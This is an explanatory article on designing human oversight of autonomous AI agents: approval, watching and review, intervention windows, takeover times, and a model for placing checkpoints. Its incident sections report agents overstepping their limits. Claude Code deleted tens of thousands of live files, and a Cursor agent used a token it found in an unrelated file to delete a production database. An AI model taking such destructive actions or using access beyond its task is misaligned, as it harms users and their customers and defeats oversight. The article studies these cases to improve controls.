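# Designing interruption and human oversight for software that keeps working on its own

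## How delegation changes the job of an interface

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal without waiting for the user between them. Its tools may include a web browser, a command line, an email account or a payment service. It may work for seconds or hours, and the person who set the task may not be watching. Human oversight means that somebody, the overseer, can notice when the agent goes wrong and do something about it in time. The overseer is often the person who set the task, but in a company it may be a colleague or an operations team.

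To oversee an agent, a person needs interruption points, which are places in ongoing work where they can step in, either because the agent asks or because the work can safely halt there. Designers have to create these points for an agent, whereas programs that people operate by hand have many that nobody had to design.

### The pause between clicks

A word processor or a file browser does nothing until the user clicks. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman named this style "direct manipulation" in 1982. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), he listed its features as rapid, small and reversible actions, selection by pointing, and a display that responds within a tenth of a second.

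Suppose someone is deleting old invoices from a shared folder by hand. They see the list shrink after each deletion, so if the wrong file disappears, they notice and restore it before moving on to the next. Now suppose they give the job to an agent. The agent misreads the date format on some of the files, deletes those too, empties the bin to free up space, and reports that it has finished. The first wrong deletion is equally small in both cases, but the agent makes more of them before anyone looks.

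People working by hand have to look at the screen to continue, so each pause between actions gives them a chance to notice an error, even if they aren't trying to check for one. Delegation removes most of those pauses, which is its appeal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some figures on how many, based on about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. Each user prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Users who knew the subject well delegated longer chains, about 12 actions per prompt compared with five for novices.

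Delegation also weakens a second safeguard, the warnings that appear before dangerous commands. Designers of ordinary software can add these warnings because they know where the dangerous commands are. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) point out in *Agent-Native Applications* that a conventional application's behaviour is largely written in advance, whereas an agent chooses its actions as it goes, from a range that nobody can easily list beforehand. A warning attached to the delete button does not appear when an agent deletes the same file from the command line.

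The length of the user's absence also matters. *The Receding User* (Dubowsky, 2026), an essay on interfaces for people who have left the room, contrasts a half-second wait, which is a pause within an action, with a thirty-minute one, which is a separate episode. The usual controls for reviewing, confirming and undoing a change are adequate for a couple of rounds of work, but after half an hour there may be a hundred changes to review.

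### Before, during or after

A person can oversee an agent by approving an action before it happens, by watching the work and stopping it, or by reviewing the result afterwards. Engineers have long drawn similar distinctions for other machines. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) reproduces a ten-level scale of them. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time, at level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human. The scale describes single decisions, so no level exactly matches watching a stream of them, though the veto at level 6 comes closest.

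Approval beforehand is the only form of oversight that can stop a harmful action before it begins. The agent sends an approval request and waits for a person to allow or refuse an action or a plan. The interface has to hold the action back until the answer arrives, reach a person who may be elsewhere, and describe the action well enough for that person to judge it. The work can proceed only as fast as people answer. People who see the same kind of request many times also stop reading it closely, an effect known as habituation, which limits how much a designer can rely on approval requests.

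An agent can run at full speed while a person watches it. The interface has to show at a glance what the agent is doing now and provide a stop control that takes effect immediately. Watching also requires the overseer to be present, and it is the most demanding role for them because hours may pass without anything needing a response.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards disrupts the overseer's schedule least but depends most on a complete record. The record must show what the agent did, including steps that are not visible in the finished product, and the overseer needs some way to reverse those actions. This works well for a draft report. But once an email has reached a customer, the overseer can only find the mistake and apologise for it.

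Most systems mix the three, and a single task may call for all of them. A user might check occasionally on the research for a purchase, approve the payment, and read the summary at the end.

### An argument from 1997

Shneiderman argued against delegation in two public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who built software agents. Maes described an agent as software that knows its user's preferences, takes initiative, adapts, and keeps running while the user does other things. One of her group's projects, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods on a user's behalf. The user might tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and take up to two months.

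She argued that computers had become too complex, and the number of things to keep track of too large, for people to handle everything themselves, and that overloaded people delegate. She accepted that this meant giving up some control, as people do with a car mechanic, and did not mind as long as the job was done well enough. Shneiderman replied that people can answer for what a system does only if they can predict it, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages everyone to treat the computer as responsible.

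An audience member asked about settings where mistakes are dangerous, such as cockpits and medical systems. Maes answered that she had been working on applications where an error, such as a bad web page suggestion, does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that always did the right thing. Shneiderman answered that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped.

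By the end, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a good deal. Maes wanted users to understand what their agents did, and to be able to take back control or bypass the agent. Shneiderman said that he could have written her closing slide, and asked agent designers to show users what was happening so that they could supervise it. Neither of them supplied a design for that supervision. Maes had kept agents to tasks where mistakes did little harm, and agents have since moved well beyond those tasks.

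*Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017) outlines an interface for automated systems such as self-driving cars, smart homes and automated factories. It defines an intervention as a user action that diverts a running system from its predefined behaviour. Schmidt and Herrmann reject continuous monitoring because people are bad at watching a reliable system for a long time and then reacting in a crisis, as experience with airline pilots shows, and because there is no point in staying involved while everything goes to plan.

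Granularity of control is the number of actions a person needs to get a result. A driver parking by hand reassesses the situation and corrects the car every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With parking assistance, the driver needs only two actions, choosing the space and starting the procedure. With a fully autonomous car, the driver gets out and leaves. An intervention interface lets the person switch quickly from coarse to fine control in exceptional cases, and then switch back.

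Six principles follow from this:

- Automated behaviour should be predictable.
- The options for intervening should be visible without being intrusive.
- People should be able to explore an intervention safely, for instance through a preview of its effects.
- Both the system's actions and the user's interventions should be easy to reverse.
- The system should demand as little attention as possible.
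- It should be clear who is in control of what.

Returning to automatic operation deserves as much care as leaving it. Schmidt and Herrmann mention truck drivers who switch off automatic distance braking, forget to switch it back on, and regularly cause accidents. A designer also has to decide whether a correction applies once, like a detour on today's drive to work, or from now on, like a change of workplace. Both problems also arise when a user pauses or redirects an agent.

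Schmidt and Herrmann argue that designers can give a system more autonomy because users will step in when it meets a situation it cannot handle. This depends on users noticing such situations, but the design is also meant to require as little of their attention as possible. The article is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it does not show how often users would notice.

### What users of coding agents do

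Programmers were the first large group to work this way, and the most detailed account of their habits is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers interactive sessions with Claude Code and, separately, a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic measured "turns", the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to sit through. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The company suggests that an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to office work may explain the decline.

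Users also changed how they oversaw the agent as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

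That reading is plausible, but the data also fit others. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just come from people finding the setting. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The interruption rate also doesn't measure unnoticed errors, because the 91% of turns that ran without interruption include both turns that went well and turns with problems nobody noticed.

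The reasons for stopping differed between the two sides, as this list of the most common ones shows.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
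| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An interface that only lets the user allow or refuse an action suits about a tenth of the times the agent stopped. Nearly half of the stops were about what the user wanted, and many interruptions had nothing to do with an error.

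In the separate sample of actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The rate probably varies widely with the type of work. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where most changes are easy to undo, but an agent that answers customers may do something irreversible with every reply.

All of this evidence comes from one vendor, Anthropic, which has an interest in users trusting its product. Anthropic's own model assigned the labels for risk, reversibility and the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations. The model also tended to label actions as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats its estimate that 73% of actions had a human in the loop as an upper bound.

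*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) independently confirms some of these findings but contradicts one. The dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Anthropic had reported that the agent asked more often than users interrupted. The two studies used different labelling methods and covered different populations (the *SWE-chat* developers are early adopters working in public). Until someone reconciles the results, it would be unwise to design an interface that relies on an agent asking when it is unsure.

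Baumann and colleagues also counted how often users pushed back after a turn had ended. Users made a correction, rejected the work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, about ten times as often as they interrupted, so most of the visible correction came afterwards. Correcting work afterwards is relatively safe in programming, because code usually sits in a draft state before it affects anyone else.

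### Longer runs and personal agents

Medians of under a minute also leave out much of the most thorough delegation, because both Anthropic analyses of Claude Code cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic notes in the later one that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. Single runs measured more recently lasted much longer. In preliminary tests for *AgentTime* (2026), agents had to re-implement existing programs without internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 worked for 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 for 17.5. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five research agents each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a draft. They made no permission requests, and the human only set an access key and opened a terminal during the runs. These were experiments, so they show what agents can do unattended rather than what is typical.

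People also run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. On one day in June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. The top 1% accumulated about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. OpenAI's staff are not typical users, and most users outside the company ran only one agent at a time. Still, more than 10% of all users ran three or more at once at some point each week, and a person running three agents cannot watch each of them closely.

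This is no longer only a matter for programmers. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working in the background after the user closes the chat. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each one runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser and connects to over 4,000 apps through plugins. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to its Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

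OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the product's help page, describes all three positions: users choose what the agent may do on its own, can pause or redirect it at any time, and review its work. In the refund example, approval sensibly comes just before a claim goes to the shop. The pause button is harder to rely on, because the agent can make a mistake while its owner is asleep or in a meeting and has no reason to press it.

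## Finding where a person can still prevent the harm

A pause button is useful only if somebody has time to press it, and that time depends on the action. The first step in designing oversight is therefore to list what the agent can do and work out, for each action, how long a person could still prevent or repair the damage if it went wrong.

### Rating the actions

The list should start from the agent's tools and permissions, because a list based on the task will leave out the steps nobody expected. If an agent can run commands in a folder, it can delete everything in that folder, even if its job is to correct a typo there.

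Each action then needs four ratings:

- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the action, who that is, and until when.
- Reach: whether it affects anything beyond the user's own files, such as a customer or a shared database.
- Speed: how much the agent can do before a person could respond.
- Visibility: how soon an error would show, and to whom.

Actions that look alike can get very different ratings. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that click and type on a screen with agents that issue commands. A single shell command can carry out many small steps, so a mistake in it usually does more damage, though it also leaves a clearer record. A click is a much smaller action, but it is just as dangerous if it confirms a deletion. Each click or command should therefore be rated by the worst thing it could do with the agent's permissions, rather than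 by its type.

### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first visible sign of an error and the moment its harm can no longer be prevented or undone. Visibility determines when the window opens and reversibility when it closes. A person can prevent the harm only if their whole response fits inside it:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < intervention window

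Some errors have no window at all, such as an email to the wrong customer that nobody notices until the customer replies.

Other errors cause harm gradually, as when an agent deletes files one after another. Each file may be unrecoverable once deleted, but a person can still protect the rest. The loss is roughly the rate of deletion multiplied by the response time. The designer has to decide how large a loss is tolerable, and dividing that by the rate gives the window for stopping the agent.

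### How quickly people take over

Researchers on automated driving have timed human responses in detail, because some cars hand control back to a driver who may be reading or watching a video. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It distinguishes the time the driver needs (takeover time) from the time the car allows (the time budget). Takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%.

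*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) covered 129 studies and found that drivers needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from the automation. Individual studies' means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the alert was a sound or a vibration. They were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or looking at something else.

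However, the average takeover time is the wrong figure to design for, because most drivers respond quickly and a few take far longer. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), takeovers without time pressure took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) make the same point about their own meta-analysis, noting that collisions are outliers and a mean hides them. They add that the participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well.

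People can need more warning to respond well than to respond quickly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises experiments on how early the car should warn the driver. In one, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. In another, drivers were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds. The experiments differed in design, so their figures can't be compared directly, but they suggest that understanding a situation takes several times as long as reacting to it.

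The last term in the budget, the time for a stop to take effect, is easy to forget. Wang and Zhou examined recordings from ordinary roads of cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after they had control. The danger therefore kept growing for a while after the person had acted, but this doesn't mean that taking over made things worse, since drivers tend to step in when a situation is already deteriorating.

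A warning can also come too late for anyone to act on. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars warned the driver only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Those cars would need to detect the problem earlier or stay in the lane without the driver's help, since a louder alarm would achieve little.

### From the car to the office

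For office work, these figures are mainly a lower limit. A driver is already in the seat, facing the road, and responds with a practised movement. Someone overseeing an agent may be in a meeting, and when they return they have to work out what has happened from a list of commands or a half-finished spreadsheet. If they check the agent every ten minutes, it can take them ten minutes just to notice a problem, and the few seconds needed to press a button add little to the delay.

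Most of the experiments also measure takeover time from an alert. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates such alerts with a 64.7% shorter takeover time. An agent that has misunderstood its task usually gives no alert because it detects no problem.

The overseer's job is easier than the driver's in one respect, because an overseer can often just halt the work and think afterwards, while a driver who takes over must drive well immediately. Someone who is watching closely, has a working stop button and sees an obvious error could plausibly respond in a few seconds. Ten seconds is a reasonable round figure for this favourable case, though it is an assumption, not a measurement.

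### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The original post is gone, as TechRadar noted in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the details now come from press summaries. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest summary in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something") and points out that nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

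The developer had asked for a series of repairs to software that analyses stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and ten of the eleven jobs went without trouble. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another location on the disk, in this case the live project. The script followed them and deleted what was there.

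Over the whole run, the script removed an average of about 468 live files a second. A person who needed ten seconds to respond would have lost about 4,700 files. A person who responded in 2.72 seconds, the drivers' average, would still have lost about 1,270. To lose no more than 100, somebody would have had to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and stop the script in about a fifth of a second.

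A ten-second response would still have saved nine-tenths of the files, but only if the person watching had seen the error immediately, which is doubtful. The script was supposed to delete files, so a stream of deletions would have looked normal. A script that follows a junction would also normally list the files under the mirror's own path, as if they belonged there. The clearest sign would have been the total of 55,550 deletions in the log, because only 7,332 of those files belonged to the mirror.

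The agent sent the developer a message telling him to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished. The script had also damaged the local Git repository, which held the project's version history, and there was no up-to-date copy elsewhere. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names although their contents were gone, so a quick check afterwards could have wrongly suggested that the files were intact.

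A technical limit would have prevented harm that a person watching the script could not. If the script had been unable to write outside the mirror, the junctions would have done no harm. A cap of 7,332 deletions, the number of files in the mirror, would have saved at least 40,886 live files, regardless of the order in which the script deleted files. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files commands can access, but Antipov notes that it does not run on Windows without an added Linux layer.

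### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened to the company's database in April 2026. He was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted.

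The volume held the live customer database. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds, and many reports repeated the figure, but it is little help in judging whether anyone could have intervened. The file deletion was a long series of small losses, so somebody could have stopped it partway. At PocketOS, however, the agent sent a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Closing Cursor one second later would probably have made no difference, because the request had already left the computer.

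In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that volumes deleted through the company's website remained recoverable for 48 hours, while the same deletion sent by a program took effect at once and could not be undone. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which would have left plenty of time if the agent had gone through the website. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

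Crane and Railway disagree on some points. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token did not make the choice clear. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, and restored his customers' data from a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data, and says that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Press reports added errors. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes a 30-hour outage and says that Anthropic operates Cursor. Crane wrote that he had waited 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover the data, and Anthropic only supplied the model.

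Only Railway could undo the deletion, and it did so after customers had arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars for which the rental firms had no bookings. A reversibility rating should record how long a repair takes as well as whether it is possible, because some of the harm is permanent if the repair comes after the data is needed.

Somebody could have stepped in earlier, when the agent searched unrelated files for a credential. That search already went beyond the agent's task, and a system that flagged it would have given a person a chance to intervene before the deletion. Crane does not say how much time passed between the search and the deletion.

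### When nobody is looking

A long window doesn't guarantee that a person will prevent the harm either. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, on Google's AI developer forum, Saw_Moe posted an agent's account of deleting the source code of an entire web application while trying to remove one conflicting folder. The command had been running for more than 16 minutes and included an option that suppresses the usual request for confirmation. The report doesn't establish when the important files were deleted, but a person who had noticed in the first minute would have had time to read the command, look at the folder and stop it.

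When designers estimate the time to notice, they should count only the hours when somebody will be looking. An eighteen-hour window that falls mostly at night may contain only two or three such hours.

### Choosing the kind of control

The ratings now narrow down the choice between approving, watching and reviewing.

If the window is shorter than a person's realistic response time, or if there is no window, the control has to take effect before the harm occurs. A person or an automatic reviewer (a program that allows or blocks actions in a person's place) can check the action before it runs. The control can also be a technical limit, such as a token that cannot delete volumes. A limit has the advantage of changing the rating itself. Once an agent cannot reach the live database, its deletions in the test environment need much less attention.

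If the window is long enough and somebody will be there to use it, the agent can go ahead while that person watches and stops it when necessary. This works only if the error is visible in what the person is watching. An alert can help the person notice sooner if the system can detect the problem.

If an action is easy to reverse and affects only the user's own files, reviewing it afterwards is usually enough. The review needs a set date before the undo period expires, because nobody will go looking for an error they haven't noticed. Designers can also give reviewers more time by delaying the action or keeping a copy, which may be easier than finding a faster reviewer.

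A person asked to check every action before it runs would get used to the checks and pay less attention to them. The ratings are meant to reserve these checks for the actions that need them.

### An agent that handles invoices

In a hypothetical example, a company gives an agent 200 supplier invoices at 2 p.m. The agent reads them, updates the ledger, emails suppliers about missing details and schedules the payments, finishing at 3 p.m. The accounts clerk, who works from 8:30 a.m. to 5:30 p.m., can cancel the payments until the bank sends them at 9 the next morning.

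| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | Speed | When an error would show | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | None | Seconds | When someone compares the figures with the invoice | Review afterwards |
| Add a ledger entry | Yes, with a correcting entry, until the month's accounts close | Colleagues who use the figures | Seconds | When someone reconciles the accounts, perhaps weeks later | Review before the accounts close |
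| Email a supplier | No | Outside the company | Immediate | When the supplier replies, if they do | Check before sending |
| Schedule a payment | Yes, until 9 a.m.; after that only if the supplier returns the money | Outside the company | Seconds to schedule, 18 hours or more to leave | At once, in the list of scheduled payments | Watch the list and cancel errors |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment goes out | Outside the company | Immediate | When the real supplier asks for the money | Check before the change, or deny permission |

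Suppose the agent reads an invoice for $1,250 as $12,500 and schedules that amount. The wrong figure is in the payment list by 3 p.m., which leaves 18 hours to cancel the payment before it goes out at 9 a.m. If the clerk opens the list at 4:30, spends three minutes comparing the payment with the order and twenty minutes reaching the supplier to confirm the amount, and then takes a minute to cancel, the payment is stopped by 4:54. If the clerk first opens the list at 8:50 the next morning, the same 24 minutes of work end at 9:14, after the money has gone out. For "watch and cancel" to work as a control, the company has to schedule the afternoon check as part of someone's job.

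The reading step in the first row changes nothing itself, but the misread amount also goes into the ledger and perhaps into an email. A mistake in a safe action can therefore cause damage through a dangerous action that uses its result. How far apart to place the checks along such a chain is a separate decision.

The last row is easy to miss, because changing bank details looks like any other edit to a supplier's record. A forged invoice with a new account number could lead the agent to change those details, and every later payment to that supplier would then go to the forger. Each payment would show the right name and amount, so the clerk could check the list carefully and still find nothing wrong.

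## Placing checkpoints in a long task

When an agent misreads one figure on an invoice, the mistake can spread to the ledger, an email and a payment. A checkpoint is a planned stop where a person or a program checks the work before the agent continues. A checkpoint soon after the agent reads the invoice would keep the mistake from spreading, but having a clerk check each of 200 invoices would take the clerk's whole afternoon. The designer has to decide how many steps the agent may take between checks and which steps need their own check.

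### How errors compound

If a task succeeds only when every step is right, the chance of a faultless run is the product of the chances for each step, or p^N for N steps that each have probability p of being right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets 99% of its steps right. Its chance of a faultless run falls below one half at 69 steps. At 95% per step, the chance falls below one half at 14 steps.

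The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody, including the agent, repairs an error. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 19 models, which had to complete chains of up to 20 linked subtasks in simulated web services. For chains of two, the product of the single-subtask success rates matched the results almost exactly. For chains of 20, it predicted 41.4% success, but the models achieved 74.4%. This last comparison excludes most of the tasks that no model passed.

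Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covered only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. The rest probably comes from clustering, where a model that handles the early subtasks in one setting tends to handle the later ones too. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It adds that the alternative is no less severe, because runs tend to go either well or badly wrong.

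Knowing whether errors are more likely early or late in a run would help a designer place checkpoints. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. He later changed his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which could be taken as a reason to check mostly at the start. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that differences between tasks can produce the same curves. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per step and the other half 1%. After 20 steps, the average risk among the surviving runs falls from 5.5% to about 2% because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though the risk within each task hasn't changed. In that case, a designer should check the hard tasks more often throughout.

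### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete method for spacing checks. The researchers first watched eight people supervise three real agents on five tasks, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and editing an image. For most of the session, participants saw the work only after the agent had finished.

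Seven of the eight participants disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. When the result was wrong, they had to search the whole history for the mistake, and the agent then had to redo everything that followed from it. Checking every step was no better, and one participant would rather have done the task alone.

Participants mostly handled errors in the same order. They confirmed whether the current result was right and, if it wasn't, went back through the history to diagnose the first wrong step. Then they told the agent how to correct it, and the agent redid that step and the ones after it. Frequent checks increase the time spent confirming, while rare checks increase the time spent diagnosing and redoing. The model computes the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

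### The model

The work starts out correct, and after each step it is either correct or incorrect. If it is correct before a step, the probability that it stays correct is that step's success probability. Once it is incorrect, it stays incorrect until somebody fixes it. The system can't see whether the work is correct, so after each step it either lets the agent continue or asks the person to look.

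If the person finds the work correct at a checkpoint, everything up to that point counts as verified. If not, they return to the last verified step and check the later ones in order until they find the first error.

T[i,j] is the expected time to finish the task when the person has verified the work up to step i and will next check it after step j. In slightly simplified notation:

T[i,j] = C(j) + P(i,j) × V(j) + the sum, for each m from i+1 to j, of F(i,m) × [D(i,m) + K(m) + R(m,j) + V(m−1)]

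The symbols have these meanings:

- C(j) is the time to confirm whether the work is correct after step j.
- P(i,j) is the chance that all the steps from i+1 to j are right, which is the product of their success probabilities.
- V(j) is the expected time still needed once the work is verified up to step j, if the system chooses the best next check. It is the smallest of the values T[j,k] for all later steps k, and it is zero after the last step.
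- F(i,m) is the chance that m is the first wrong step. It is the product of the success probabilities of the steps between i and m, times the chance that step m fails.
- D(i,m) is the time to diagnose the error by looking at each step from i+1 to m.
- K(m) is the time to tell the agent how to correct step m.
- R(m,j) is the time for the agent to redo steps m to j.
- V(m−1) appears because, after the redo, the work is verified only up to the step before the error.

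Zhou and colleagues leave K(m) out when they compute the schedule, since somebody has to correct each error wherever the checks are.

The calculation uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step. Nothing remains to be done after that step, so the best choice at the step before it is easy to find. The value of that choice then helps find the best choice one step earlier, and so on back to the start. The system can store the results in a table and look up the next check after every correction, unless the agent changes its plan.

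### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a task whose five steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. Without checks, all five steps succeed in about 32% of runs.

If the person has verified the first four steps, the next check can only come after step 5, and it takes one unit. There is a 15% chance that step 5 is wrong. In that case, diagnosing the error takes one unit, redoing the step takes another, and the same check is then repeated. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives V(4) ≈ 1.53.

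If the person has verified three steps, there is a choice. A check after step 4 leads to an expected 3.06 units, whereas going straight to step 5 takes 2.39, so the extra check isn't worth making. Continuing back to the start gives this table:

| Steps verified so far | Best next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
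| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 0 | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The best schedule is therefore to check after steps 2 and 5. It takes about 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These totals leave out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule.

The first check comes early because the first two steps have only a 49% chance of both being right. If the agent builds on them unchecked, it will often have to repeat the later work. The last three steps have a 65% chance of all being right and can share one check.

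The paper prints a denser schedule for this example, with checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. Its equation doesn't give that schedule with these values, so the paper may have used a slightly different calculation. In both schedules, the checks are closer together near the weak steps.

In a simulated 16-step task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the model likewise placed more of its checks at those steps. When every step was equally reliable, the model checked after almost every step if reliability was 70% or below, but only once, at the end, if it was 99%.

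If errors are rare and all steps are alike, the model gives a rule of thumb for longer tasks: the best number of steps between checks is roughly the square root of 2c / (e × (d + r)), where c is the time to confirm, e is the chance of an error per step, and d and r are the times to diagnose and redo one step. In the 16-step simulation, a confirmation took 10 seconds, a diagnosis 3 seconds and a redo 10 seconds. With those times and 99% reliability, the rule gives a check about every 12 steps. A 16-step task may not need a check in the middle, but a 200-step task does. Because of the square root, reducing the error rate to a quarter only halves how often checks are needed.

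### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight participants supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, with an assumed success rate of 87.5% to 93% per step. Every participant tried both schedules on each kind of task, with an error planted at the same point in both.

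The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

Every paired trial contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had none, and the intermediate checks would only have added time to those runs. The average saving in ordinary use could therefore be smaller than in the trials, though runs with several errors would raise it.

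The experiment also didn't compare the model with a simpler rule, such as a check every four steps. A separate simulation did test randomly placed checks, and the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best of them. All steps in that simulation were equally reliable, so there was little to gain from careful placement. A team that knows only its agent's average error rate can probably get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks.

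Placement can matter more when a program does the checking. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), several AI agents passed work along a chain to produce a report, and the experimenters planted false figures in it. With no check, 60.7% of the false figures survived. One automatic check at the end reduced that to 58.4%, while the same check after every handover reduced it to 16.2%. Much of the difference arose because the final check could detect an error but had no way to get it corrected. The agent or somebody else should always be able to fix the errors a checkpoint finds.

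### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, incorrect work stays incorrect until a person steps in. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and office software, and found that the agents repaired 725 of them without help. The median repair took two steps in desktop tasks and three on the web. A check immediately after a weak step may interrupt a person over an error the agent was about to fix, and waiting two or three steps would avoid some of these interruptions. Waiting is reasonable only if the agent can't do lasting damage in the meantime.

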